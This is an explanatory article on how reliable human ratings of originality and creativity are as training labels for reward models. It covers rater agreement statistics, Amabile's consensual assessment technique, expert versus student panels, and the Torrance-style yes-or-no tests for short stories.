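# How reliable human ratings of originality and creativity are as training labels for language models

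## What is rated, how agreement is measured, and what a reward model does with the ratings

Developers can train a large language model to produce less predictable text by using people's judgements of what is original. People rate or compare pieces of text, and developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores new text. They then use the scores to train the language model or to choose the best of several drafts. Psychologists have gathered ratings of this kind for decades, on poems, collages and unusual uses for a brick, and much of what is known about their reliability comes from that work.

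Suppose a developer asks three people to rate the originality of two stories, A and B, from 1 to 5. The first rater gives A a 5 and B a 4, the second gives them 3 and 2, and the third gives them 2 and 4. A wins a majority vote, but both stories average 3.33. Whether the developer can use this result as a training label depends on why the third rater disagreed and how well any of these scores predicts what a much larger group would think.

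### Originality, creativity and the form of the question

An originality rating is a person's judgement of how new or unusual a text or idea is. A creativity rating is broader. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, a review of how researchers assess creativity, report that definitions of a creative product usually centre on originality and appropriateness (some writers prefer usefulness, value or effectiveness to appropriateness), and that researchers still disagree about the definition. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, a collection of story comparisons for training and testing reward models, use a similar pair, novelty and value. A page of random words could score high on novelty and very low on value. A creativity rating therefore combines two judgements, and each rater decides how much weight to give each one.

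Some researchers have raters score each quality separately. In *CLIN* (2026), five people scored 200 short Persian texts from 1 to 3 on six dimensions, including originality and creativity. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, left the word "creativity" off the rating scale because people understand it in different ways, which might bias their scores. Their raters judged answers to prompts such as "uses for a brick" on a scale from very obvious to very imaginative.

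The form of the question also affects what ratings record, and it may affect how much raters agree. A numerical score shows how far apart two texts are, but people use scales differently. A yes-or-no question needs no scale, but it doesn't distinguish between two stories that both pass. A choice between two texts gives their order directly, even when the rater can barely tell them apart. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, shared judgement made up a larger part of yes-or-no answers than of answers on a multi-point scale. Because that study was about faces, it is only weak evidence about ratings of short stories.

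### The four parts of a rating

Statisticians treat a rating as a sum. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out the version that most reliability statistics rest on, here with the terms renamed for texts and raters:

rating = overall mean + item value + rater severity + rater-by-item taste + error

Item value is how far above or below the average text a very large panel of raters would place a text. It need not be originality in any deeper sense. Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything high or low. Taste is a rater's own liking for a particular text, apart from that tendency. Error is whatever would change if the same person rated the same text again.

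The first two raters in the example differ by two points on both stories and agree on the order, so severity alone could explain the gap between them. The third rater reverses the order, which severity cannot explain. The cause could be taste (this person really finds B more original) or error (the rater was tired, for example). One round of ratings cannot distinguish the two, and Liljequist and colleagues merge them into a single noise term. To tell them apart, the developer would have to give the third rater both stories again some weeks later. If the rater scores B higher again, taste is the better explanation.

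Hass and colleagues measured this kind of split for creativity. Three lay raters, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored 2,091 answers from 80 people. Rater severity accounted for 27 per cent of the variance on prompts that asked for unusual uses of an object, and 57 per cent on prompts that asked for the consequences of an imaginary event. The interaction between rater and person accounted for 1.2 and 2.5 per cent respectively. So the raters differed much more in how high they scored overall than in which people they scored higher. These figures come from averages over each person's answers to a prompt, which smooth out some of the differences in taste and some of the error. Agreement on single answers or single stories would probably be lower.

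Severity has a convenient property for anyone who builds labels from comparisons. If one rater judges both stories, the difference between the two scores is

(item value of A − item value of B) + (taste for A − taste for B) + (error on A − error on B)

and severity has dropped out. It comes back as soon as the developer compares a score for A from one rater with a score for B from another. With raters as far apart as those on the consequences prompts, that comparison would mostly show who had the stricter reader.

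How much raters agree can depend on who they are and the conditions they work under. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* notes that experienced raters tend to agree more, that a heavy mental workload can increase disagreement, and that rating instructions often vary between laboratories.

### Statistics for one rater and statistics for a panel

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in a set of ratings that comes from item value. If item value accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in ratings of a set of stories, severity for 20, taste for 30 and error for 20, then one rater's score has an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.30. This version counts a difference in severity as disagreement. The consistency version leaves severity out of the total, because a strict rater can still put the stories in the right order, and gives 30/80, or 0.375.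 Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to report both when severity differs between raters.

Averaging the scores of several raters leaves the variance from item value unchanged and divides all other variance by the number of raters. With ten raters, the 70 points of unwanted variance shrink to 7, and the ICC rises to 30/37, or 0.81. This higher figure is called the pooled ICC. Cronbach's alpha, the conventional statistic in much creativity research, is the consistency version of the pooled ICC, which here is 30/(30 + 5), or 0.86. Both numbers describe the reliability of the panel's average score, not of any one member's score.

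Yes-or-no answers call for a different calculation. Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer and corrects it for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters say yes to 80 per cent of stories, two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 68 per cent of the time, so an observed agreement of 80 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.375. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement). It can handle missing ratings, and it can count a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 2. Differences in raters' severity and taste lower both statistics, as does error. Both normally describe the reliability of individual ratings, while Cronbach's alpha usually describes that of a panel's combined ratings, and the shared name "alpha" has probably caused some confusion.

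| Statistic | Kind of rating | Does severity count as disagreement? | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-rater ICC, absolute agreement | Numerical scores | Yes | One rater |
| Single-rater ICC, consistency | Numerical scores | No | One rater |
| Pooled ICC | Numerical scores | Depends on the version | A panel's average |
| Cronbach's alpha | Numerical scores | No | A panel's average |
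| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, such as yes or no | Yes | One rater |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or scores | Yes | One rater |

A researcher who knows the single-rater reliability r can work out the pooled reliability for k raters with the Spearman-Brown formula:

pooled = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.30 and ten raters, the formula gives 3/3.7, the same 0.81 as before; with three raters it gives 0.56. Solving for r gives r = pooled / (k − (k − 1) pooled), which is useful when a published study reports only the panel's figure.

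In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested how averaging ratings affects reliability on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people each scored for similarity of meaning. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of thirteen had 0.95. They then collected two new sets of thirteen ratings per pair and compared them. Agreement between the sets rose from 0.574 with one rating each to 0.940 with thirteen, and the Spearman-Brown formula closely predicted this rise from only two ratings per pair. Wong and Paritosh know of no such formula for kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. A developer who takes majority votes on yes-or-no questions can still measure the panel's reliability by hiring a second panel and comparing the two sets of majority votes.

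By the same arithmetic, a large panel can show high agreement even when each rater's label is unreliable. Cseh and Jeffries recount a study in which 106 college students and ten poets rated the creativity of more than 200 poems. Agreement was .94 among the students and .83 among the poets, but when the student panel was cut to ten, its agreement fell to .53. Applying the formula in reverse gives a reliability of about 0.33 for a single poet and about 0.10 for a single student. If a developer relied on the .94 and bought one student's opinion per poem, roughly nine-tenths of the variance in the scores would not reflect a common judgement, even leaving aside differences in rater severity.

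Cseh and Jeffries conclude that large panels can inflate consensus, and they compare the danger to a false positive. Wong and Paritosh raise nearly the opposite concern, that researchers who use averaged ratings but report only single-rater agreement make their data look less reliable than they are. Both complaints are fair, because they concern different mismatches between the ratings used and the reliability reported. The average rating from 106 students is stable, but its reliability doesn't carry over to a label that one person produced. Wong and Paritosh ask researchers to publish both the single-rater figure and the figure for the average, which would resolve most of the disagreement.

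Many do not, and the literature is hard to compare as a result. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists published agreement figures for many aspects of writing and marks those that belong to an aggregate. The ten poets' .83 has the mark. A figure of .12 for crowd ratings of how funny 10,000 texts are does not. Side by side they differ by a factor of seven; with the poets converted to a single rater, by a factor of less than three. (The underlying coefficients are not identical, so the comparison is rough.)

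Single raters are sometimes more reliable than this. Pellegrino, Saretzki and Benedek (2025), in *Controlling Rater Effects in Divergent Thinking Assessment*, reanalysed 4,752 suggested uses for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope. Three raters had scored each use from 1 to 5 for creativity, based on uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness. The pooled ICC was between .84 and .91, which implies roughly .64 to .77 for one rater. These were short answers to a fixed question, and raters have many more things to disagree about in a story.

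The items being rated also affect the reliability figure directly, because the variance in item value is the numerator of the fraction. If that variance is halved in the invented example, from 30 to 15, and the raters stay the same, the single-rater ICC drops from 0.30 to 0.18. The study of face judgements found a corresponding effect in real data, where a more diverse set of faces raised the shared part of the variance. Two drafts that one language model writes for the same prompt may well be more alike than two poems by different people, so a reliability figure from the poems may not apply to the drafts.

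### From preference pairs to a reward model

Reward models commonly learn from preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers can ask raters to pick the better response or infer it from other signals. Fein and colleagues built 43,827 training pairs from Reddit, where people post stories in reply to a shared writing prompt and readers vote for the ones they like.

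One of their designs starts from an existing language model and adds a single layer at the end that turns a story into one number, its reward. The model scores each story on its own. The Bradley-Terry formulation, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then converts the gap between two rewards into the probability that people prefer the first story:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

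Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the Bradley-Terry loss, as small as possible over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(reward of chosen story − reward of rejected story)

The loss is 0.13 when the gap is 2 in the direction of the label, and 2.13 when it is 2 in the other direction. Each pair corrects the model with strength 1 − σ(gap), so the pairs on which the model and the label differ most have the most influence. This is how training corrects the model's errors when the label is right, but the correction is just as large when the label is wrong and the model had the order right.

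The loss in this form does not account for how many raters supported a label. If a developer takes the majority vote for the two stories at the start and enters A as the winner, the effect on the model is the same as if the vote had been unanimous, and training can keep widening the gap between A and B. If the developer enters the three votes as separate pairs, the loss for those stories is lowest where σ(gap) equals two-thirds, which is a gap of about 0.69, or a mild preference for A. The developer could also discard the pair, much as Fein and colleagues dropped pairs of stories whose vote counts differed by less than 25 per cent. A split result is therefore usable, and keeping all the votes represents it more faithfully than recording only the majority. But three votes are still a small sample, and the lower the single-rater reliability, the more of these labels a very large panel would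 reverse.

A developer can use a trained reward model to pick the best of a language model's outputs without changing the language model. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked the stories by reward, and asked people to compare the top story with the bottom one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the language model itself. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. This trains the language model toward whatever the reward model learned from its labels, including any consistent errors.

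### Reliability and validity

Agreement statistics measure reliability, which is how much raters agree, but they can't show validity, which is whether the ratings measure originality. For example, if every rater always preferred the longer story, their ratings would be perfectly reliable but would measure length rather than originality.

The example is realistic. In the Reddit data, before Fein and colleagues corrected for length, the longer story won in 65 per cent of pairs. They removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model they trained without this step strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The Reddit readers had not been asked about originality. Their votes contained a real and repeatable signal, but part of it reflected length or something correlated with length.

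Explicit questions do not remove the problem. Hass and colleagues compared their raters' scores with those an earlier group had given the same answers using a slightly different scale. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.80 for uses of a brick and 0.82 for uses of a knife, but at 0.56 for the consequences of people being 12 inches tall and −0.10 for the consequences of no longer needing sleep. The top step of the newer scale for consequences included detail as well as imagination, so perhaps the newer raters gave credit for elaborate answers and the earlier ones for surprising ones. We could not tell from agreement within either group which had measured creativity.

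Automatic measures that use a fixed formula give the same text the same score every time, but those scores may not match human judgments. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven automatic measures with people's ratings of short stories. One measure, the Creativity Index, had almost no correlation with rated creativity, and two others had weak negative correlations with rated originality. One possible explanation is that readers see very varied vocabulary as inconsistency and rate the story lower. If so, the formulas don't measure what readers mean by originality, and readers' originality ratings depend a good deal on how coherent the story seems.

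Creativity researchers have used a partial check since the 1980s. Teresa Amabile, the psychologist who formalised the pooling of expert opinions, advised that judges of a new kind of task also rate qualities such as technical execution and aesthetic appeal, so that researchers can see whether the creativity scores are distinct from them. The developer with two stories can likewise ask the three raters which one is better written. If, over many pairs, the raters nearly always pick the same story as better written and more original, the reward model will learn to score good writing, even if the developer labels the score "originality".

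## The view that panels of experts rate creativity reliably

Amabile's advice about rating other qualities alongside creativity is part of the consensual assessment technique (CAT). Experts independently rate creative products by their own sense of creativity, and researchers pool the ratings. Psychologists have used the technique on poems, stories, collages and mathematical puzzles, and some call it the gold standard for assessing creativity. Its supporters believe that people who know a field can recognise creativity in it and will largely agree without coaching. If that is right, a developer who wants labels for original writing mainly needs to find suitable people and let them use their own judgement.

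### Amabile's definition and procedure

Amabile developed the consensual assessment technique in the late 1970s and published it in 1982. She wanted to know how people's circumstances affect their creativity, but the tests then available were designed to detect lasting differences between people. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, explain that she worked with two definitions. Her theoretical definition is based on novelty and appropriateness. For measurement, she defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers, meaning people familiar with the field, independently agree that it is. Researchers using this second definition can measure creativity without first settling what it consists of.

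The procedure starts by giving everyone the same task, one that leaves room for very different responses. In one study by the psychologist John Baer, students looked at a drawing of a girl and a boy and wrote a story in which both played a part. Because everyone had the same assignment, the judges did not have to separate the quality of a student's idea from the appeal of the topic. Amabile also preferred tasks that need little special skill, because large differences in skill would hide the effects of circumstances she was looking for.

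The judges need experience of the field, and roughly the same amount of it, but they don't need to have made anything creative themselves. Amabile at first spoke of experts, but she and her colleagues later relaxed this to people familiar enough with the kind of work to have formed standards for it. Children and adults from many backgrounds have rated paper collages reliably, while a panel for physics or computer programming would have to come from a much narrower group.

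Judges then work alone, without training or criteria. Before Amabile, researchers had often given judges a definition of creativity or practised with them until they agreed, so high agreement mainly showed that the training had worked. Agreement is harder to dismiss when the judges have never spoken to each other and have had no guidance. Baer told judges in written instructions, "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery," and asked them to rate only creativity, while acknowledging that it probably overlaps with grammar, organisation and aesthetic appeal.

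Judges rate each product relative to the others in the set and ignore any absolute standard they might hold for poetry or sculpture. If they compared poems that volunteers wrote in ten minutes with the best poems in the language, nearly all would score 1, and the ratings would contain almost no information about which volunteer did better.

Each judge also sees the products in a different random order. If ten judges read the same stories in the same order and all became harsher as they tired, their scores would fall together, and a reliability coefficient would not distinguish that shared fall from a real difference between the stories.

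After collecting the ratings, the researchers calculate how well the judges agreed, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which by convention should be at least .70. For a new kind of task, they also run a factor analysis, which finds ratings that vary together, to see whether creativity is distinct from the other qualities the judges rated. If the checks succeed, they use each product's average creativity rating as its creativity score.

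### Thirteen judges and 308 pieces of school writing

Experts usually agree closely when they rate creativity. In *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (2004), Baer, Kaufman and Gentile reported that alphas in earlier studies typically exceeded .70 and often reached .90 or more. They then ran a harder test, using pieces that had not all been written for the same task. The pieces came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American programme that had collected eighth-graders' best writing from about 125 classrooms. In some classrooms, the pupils' pieces answered as many as 30 different assignments. Baer and his colleagues chose 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems, covering every region, type of school and level of community income.

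Thirteen judges rated all the stories, narratives and poems: five writers or editors, four teachers of creative writing and four psychologists who study creativity. All of them had read eighth-graders' creative writing before. They received the papers by post, sorted each set into piles of low, medium and high creativity, and then split the piles to make six levels. The judges did not talk to each other until all the ratings were in. Inter-rater reliability (alpha) was .940 for the stories, .957 for the narratives and .868 for the poems.

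These are impressive figures for untrained people who had no definition to work from. Baer and colleagues attribute them partly to the size of the panel but mostly to the range of the writing, which came from pupils at every level of attainment. A panel would probably agree less about two drafts by the same language model.

They also made what they considered a more conservative check. For each kind of writing they drew three pairs of judges at random and correlated the two judges' scores. The correlations averaged .76 for stories, .79 for narratives and .66 for poems, which is too high to be consistent with the published alphas. For the poems, thirteen judges whose scores correlated at .66 on average would produce an alpha of about .96, well above the published .868. Only nine of the 234 possible pairs were drawn, so they may have happened to agree more than most, although this would have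 had to happen for all three kinds of writing. The alphas are the safer starting point for any estimate because they use every judge.

High agreement at one sitting could still reflect something temporary about the pieces. Baer had earlier asked the same people to write two stories or two poems eleven months apart, and their creativity scores were fairly stable. So the panels were probably responding to something lasting about the writers as well as to the individual pieces.

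### Experts and students on the same texts

Experts are scarce and expensive, so psychologists have long been tempted to use students instead. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) tested this substitution in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, the study that Cseh and Jeffries recount. Ten published poets and 106 college students rated poems from 1 to 6. The poems were SciFaiku, three-line poems of fewer than 17 syllables on a science-fiction theme, and 205 other college students had ten minutes each to write them.

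The students had a higher alpha than the poets (.935 against .832) only because there were more of them. For a panel of ten students, it was only .575. (Cseh and Jeffries give .53 for ten students on the poems, which is lower than the figure in the original paper and seems to come from the later study of fiction.) The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. One of the students' figures must be wrong, because the paper lists a highest average of 6.88 on a scale that stopped at 6, but this error doesn't necessarily affect the alphas.

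The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.216. Part of that low figure could come from noise in each panel, and there is a standard correction for this, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935) = 0.24

The correction hardly changes the figure. By this estimate, a thousand poets and a thousand students would still rank the poems very differently. The students as a group had a stable opinion about which poems were creative, but it mostly differed from the poets'.

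Short fiction gave a better result. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) collected 203 usable stories that students had written in ten minutes under the title "2305" or "execution". The ten experts were all published writers who had read student work before, and most had advanced degrees in creative writing or English. They reached an alpha of .924. The 106 students who rated the stories reached .925, equivalent to .533 for a panel of ten. The two groups' average ratings correlated at .709, or .77 after correcting for noise.

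Kaufman and his co-authors suggest that familiarity explains the difference, because most students read some fiction and few read poetry. That's plausible, but two kinds of writing are too few to test it. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Cseh and Jeffries cite one study in which novices' ratings of films correlated very highly with those of professional critics, and another in which three novices agreed with one another about fashion drawings as well as three experts did. People with intermediate experience seem to be a fair compromise, at least for writing. Gifted high-school writers agreed well with one another about the creativity of stories and poems, and their ratings correlated with those of experts.

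### What the panel figures imply for one rater

All of these coefficients describe the average of a panel. Run backwards, the Spearman-Brown formula from the previous section gives the figure for a single member. Dumas, Acar and colleagues, in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, had five research assistants score 10,449 answers from primary-school children, who had to think of things like a surprising way to use a backpack. The five judges reached an alpha of .844, so for one judge the estimate is

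0.844 / (5 − 4 × 0.844) = 0.52

The same calculation works for the expert and student panels. The last column of the table shows how many raters of the same kind a researcher would need for a pooled reliability of .80.

| Study and material | Raters | Panel alpha | Implied reliability of one rater | Raters needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baer and colleagues, school stories | 13 experts | .940 | 0.55 | 4 |
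| Baer and colleagues, personal narratives | 13 experts | .957 | 0.63 | 3 |
| Baer and colleagues, school poems | 13 experts | .868 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, SciFaiku poems | 10 poets | .832 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, SciFaiku poems | 106 students | .935 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, short fiction | 10 writers | .924 | 0.55 | 4 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, short fiction | 106 students | .925 | 0.10 | 35 |
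| Dumas and colleagues, children's answers | 5 trained assistants | .844 | 0.52 | 4 |

The three expert studies found very similar reliabilities for each kind of writing, even though their writers, judges and assignments were all different. A single expert's rating has a reliability of about 0.55 for stories and about 0.33 for poems. A single student's rating has a reliability of 0.10 to 0.12 for both. Lay raters can be more reliable than that, however. In one of Amabile's early studies, 14 people with no training in art rated 20 collages, and their pooled reliability of 0.93 implies 0.49 for a single rater.

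Developers can also estimate how closely one person's ratings would correlate with the average ratings of a very large expert panel. For a member of the same group as the panel, the expected correlation is the square root of the single-rater reliability, which gives 0.74 for one writer judging the short fiction. For one student, whose group also has somewhat different standards, it is about 0.25, and for the average of all 106 students it is 0.74. On these figures, the students' average rating predicted what writers in general would think of the stories about as well as one experienced writer's ratings did. On the poems, the students' average was a much weaker predictor than one poet's ratings (0.24 against 0.58).

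These estimates rest on the assumption that panel members are interchangeable. Real panels contain better and worse judges, and a developer who hired one person might get either. Alpha also doesn't account for some raters being harsher than others. When Dumas and colleagues counted only identical scores from the five assistants as agreement, the reliability coefficient was only .224. All five gave the same score to 588 answers, fewer than 6 per cent of the total. One child's idea, a toothbrush that comes alive and brushes your teeth for you, received scores from 1 to 5. A rater could reasonably score it low because toothbrushes are made for brushing teeth, or high because this one is alive.

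The assistants had practised together, which the CAT does not allow and which should have raised their agreement. Most answers were no longer than a sentence or two, and the assistants disagreed more about the longer ones, perhaps because each focused on a different part. If judges disagree even more about whole stories, 0.52 is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for one trained non-expert rating them.

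### Objections to the technique

Cseh and Jeffries also complain that researchers apply the name CAT to many different procedures. Some studies had two judges and one had 134. Rating scales ran from three points to ten, usually with no reason given. In one dataset each judge appears to have scored about 3,564 answers, too many for anyone to compare each with all the others. Some researchers trained their judges or let them practise and talk beforehand. Researchers often don't report whether they told judges to rate the products against one another.

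Cseh and Jeffries want clearer standards but don't propose abandoning the technique. Agreement stayed high when Baer and his colleagues dropped the common task, which defenders could cite as evidence that the technique is robust. But that result covers only one departure from the procedure, under favourable conditions, and doesn't show what happens when a judge is on the three-thousandth item. The variety of procedures also makes it misleading to speak of "the reliability of the CAT". Each coefficient describes one panel's ratings of one set of products, so a developer who borrows it for a new labelling project is assuming that the differences don't matter.

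A second worry is that judges may reward polish. Jeffries (2015), in *A CAT with caveats*, ran two pilot studies with graphic designs, and agreement was poor, at .56 for T-shirt designs and .69 for words drawn to suggest their meaning. He suspected that some judges were giving credit for technical execution and others were not. In the main study, 16 professional designers each rated 30 type designs and 30 pairs of images, all by students. For each task, eight designers had standard CAT instructions, and eight had the same instructions plus a request to rate creativity alone, even though it might overlap with technical execution or aesthetic appeal.

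With the added request, alpha was higher on both tasks, at .82 rather than .73 for type and .80 rather than .75 for images. The equivalent figures for a single rater are 0.36 and 0.25 for type, and 0.33 and 0.27 for images. Jeffries calls the differences slight, and with 30 designs and eight judges per group they could be due to chance. He puts more weight on the correlation between scores on the two tasks, which the same 30 students had completed. It was 0.43 with the added request and 0.11 without it. If some graphic designers are more creative than others across tasks, their scores should show some correlation, so the request may have helped judges to rate creativity and not just to agree. It adds only one sentence to the instructions, so a developer could reasonably include it.

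Jeffries also changed how he selected works between the pilots and the main study, which may account for more of the improvement. For the main study, he used the students' course grades to choose five works at each of six levels, which guaranteed a wide range of quality. He had noticed that the type designs in the pilot came from designers' own websites, where few people display their worst work, and that the T-shirts were mostly by beginners. Within each set, the works may have varied too little in quality for the judges to agree. The main study therefore doesn't show how well professional designers agree on work that hasn't been selected for a wide range of quality.

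Amabile concluded that her judges could tell creativity from technical quality, but Jeffries reports correlations between the two as high as .77 in Amabile's data. They could still be distinct qualities that tend to occur together in the same work, but a reward model trained on the creativity ratings could learn to reward technical quality instead.

The deepest objection is that the definition is circular. If a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers agree that it is, their agreement both defines creativity and serves as evidence that they have measured it, so no result could show that a unanimous panel was wrong. In *Beyond New and Appropriate* (2012), Kaufman and Baer reply that agreement alone was never supposed to be enough, and that the judges' expertise makes the ratings valid. They point out that non-experts might agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium,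 which would tell us nothing about film. Nobel and Pulitzer committees also rely on expertise, and only other experts can overrule their judgments, perhaps later, because standards change.

This is a good defence of asking experts, but it makes choosing the experts the difficult part. Kaufman and Baer describe a study by Maud Hickey of children's musical compositions, in which music theorists and several kinds of teacher agreed among themselves but three composers did not. Hickey could not use the composers' ratings. Composers presumably know at least as much about composing as schoolteachers do, and if researchers keep the groups that agree and drop those that don't, published results will overstate how much experts agree. Kaufman and Baer would probably answer that the right experts for children's work are people who know children's work, and they say something close to this about poems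 by fourth-graders. That may well be true, but researchers should decide who the right experts are before seeing how closely each group agrees.

*Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* argues that people often contest creative work because it is new, while averaging favours work that nobody objects to. If five judges give one story 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 and another 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, the second has the higher average, 3.6 to 3.4, although three of the five judges preferred the first. The proposed remedy keeps the CAT and adds a second step, in which researchers sort products by how much the judges disagreed as well as by average score, then study the contested ones separately. The contested stories might be the most interesting part of the data for a developer who wants less predictable writing, but they will also include stories that one judge misread, and the spread of scores doesn't show which stories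 those are.

### Ranking within one study and labelling at scale

Amabile designed the technique to compare groups of products in an experiment, such as 50 stories written under one condition and 50 written under another. Errors in the scores of individual stories largely cancel out when averaged over 50 stories, so a moderately reliable panel can show which group is more creative on average. When Kaufman and colleagues consider whether novices could replace experts in rating short fiction, they require a correlation with the experts' ratings of about .90 for individual results and somewhat less for group comparisons.

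Each preference pair gets its own label, and the reward model learns from that label even if errors across pairs would cancel out in an overall average. Given the single-rater figures above, a pooled reliability of .90 would require 8 expert writers for each piece of short fiction and 19 poets for each poem. The 13 judges of the school writing made 4,004 ratings in total. If ten experts compared the stories in each of the 43,827 pairs that Fein and colleagues took from Reddit, they would have to make 438,270 comparisons, reading two stories for each.

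Preference pairs suit the technique in one respect, because CAT ratings are comparative by design and choosing between two stories for the same prompt is a simple comparison. Scores are harder to use because they depend on the batch. A 5 in a weak batch may be worse than a 3 in a strong one, so a developer who splits thousands of stories into batches can't put the scores on a common scale without further work. Kaufman and colleagues mention a partial solution of including the same few pieces in every batch and using them to align the scores, but they say that full standardisation isn't possible.

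Developers could also train cheaper raters to imitate experts. Kaufman and his co-authors describe an experiment by Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran, who had five people with backgrounds in psychology study drawings that experts had already scored, and then rate 20 new ones. Their ratings correlated with those of five artists at .87 for drawing quality and .90 for overall creative effect. Dollinger and Shafran accepted that this was no longer the CAT, and nobody knows whether it would work for stories. Even if it does, a developer would still need experts to score a first set of examples for every new kind of text.

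## The view that creativity should be split into separate yes-or-no tests

A developer can also try to get steadier ratings by asking narrower questions. Judges in a consensual assessment have no criteria, so a low score for a story could reflect its plot, its prose or its ending, and the score alone doesn't show which. Supporters of a different approach split creativity into parts and ask a yes-or-no question about each. Raters then have less freedom to weigh the parts differently, and a developer can see which ones they disagree about. The main example for fiction is the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW), a set of fourteen yes-or-no tests for short stories that Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Art or Artifice?*

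### From four dimensions to fourteen questions

The psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance published the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking in 1966. People respond to open-ended problems, such as finding unusual uses for an object, and scorers assess the responses on four dimensions. Fluency is the number of meaningful ideas, flexibility is the variety of categories they fall into, originality is how unusual they are, and elaboration is how much detail they contain. Someone who lists twelve uses for a brick, all of which involve building a wall, would score high on fluency and low on flexibility.

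The dimensions needed new definitions because a short story isn't a list of ideas. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited eight writing experts: three university teachers of creative writing, three students on master's courses in fiction, a writer of young adult fiction and a screenwriter. Each had 20 minutes to propose up to five measures for each dimension, then revised them after reading a very short story from the *New Yorker*. Together they produced 126 measures. Three of the researchers sorted these into 14 groups, with advice from a novelist who teaches creative writing, and chose one measure to represent each group. If a measure wasn't already a question, they used GPT-4 to turn it into one.

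Five of the resulting tests belong to fluency. They cover pacing, the balance of scene and summary, literary devices, the ending and overall coherence. Flexibility has tests for convincing perspectives, for the balance between characters' inner lives and outward action, and for turns that are both surprising and appropriate. The elaboration tests cover setting, character development and subtext. The originality tests are:

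- **Form:** "Does the story show originality in its form?"
- **Thought:** "Is the story an original piece of writing without any cliches?"
- **Theme and content:** whether an average reader will "obtain a unique and original idea from reading it".

The TTCW uses the old names for rather different things. Its fluency tests don't measure the number of ideas, and most of the fourteen tests are about literary craft. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the tests for balance may disadvantage experimental work, and that the test for form may underrate a story that is inventive within a strict traditional structure. They also warn that their experts came from "highbrow" literary fiction and may share its Western biases. The group was small, and a single lecturer contributed to ten of the fourteen tests and was the only source for two.

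Chakrabarty and colleagues chose yes-or-no answers partly because earlier research found that reliability and validity don't depend on how many points a rating scale has. Before answering each question, experts read an explanation of what it means, which GPT-4 drafted and three experts checked. They also write a short reason for each answer. The researchers present this as an application of the consensual assessment technique, and they kept its reliance on experts who work independently. But they gave the experts criteria, so some of the agreement could come from the shared instructions.

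### Ten experts and 48 stories

To try out the tests, Chakrabarty and colleagues took 12 *New Yorker* stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. They summarized each plot in one sentence and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story from it. The models tended to write less than requested, so the researchers prompted them to expand their drafts until each was within 200 words of the original. This largely removed length as a reason to prefer the professional story.

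Ten new experts rated the stories: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with master's degrees in fiction or poetry. Three of them read each group of four stories, in shuffled order and without knowing who had written them. They applied all fourteen tests to one story before moving on to the next, though they could go back and change their answers. With three experts per story, the 48 stories received 2,016 labels in total.

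On average, the *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7 per cent of the fourteen tests, Claude's stories 30.0 per cent, GPT-4's 27.9 per cent and GPT-3.5's 8.7 per cent. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.41 across the tests and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. For the originality tests, it was 0.41 for form, 0.40 for thought, and 0.66 for theme and content. Together with the pass rates, these values imply that two experts gave the same answer about 82 per cent of the time on form, 71 per cent on thought, and 87 per cent on theme and content.

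The experts' written reasons suggest why the test for clichés did worst. One expert wrote that a Claude story avoided overused expressions but had hackneyed ideas. Another reader could accept both points and still pass the story, because "cliché" in the question could mean a phrase or an idea. An expert commented that the almost random events in a GPT-4 story gave it a vague kind of originality but felt thoughtless. A yes-or-no question can therefore still combine several judgements that raters have to weigh. The question about theme and content might be easier to agree on because it concerns an average reader, which leaves less room for the expert's own taste. That can't be the whole explanation, since the test for subtext also reached 0.66 and has no such wording.

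### The case for counting the tests a story passes

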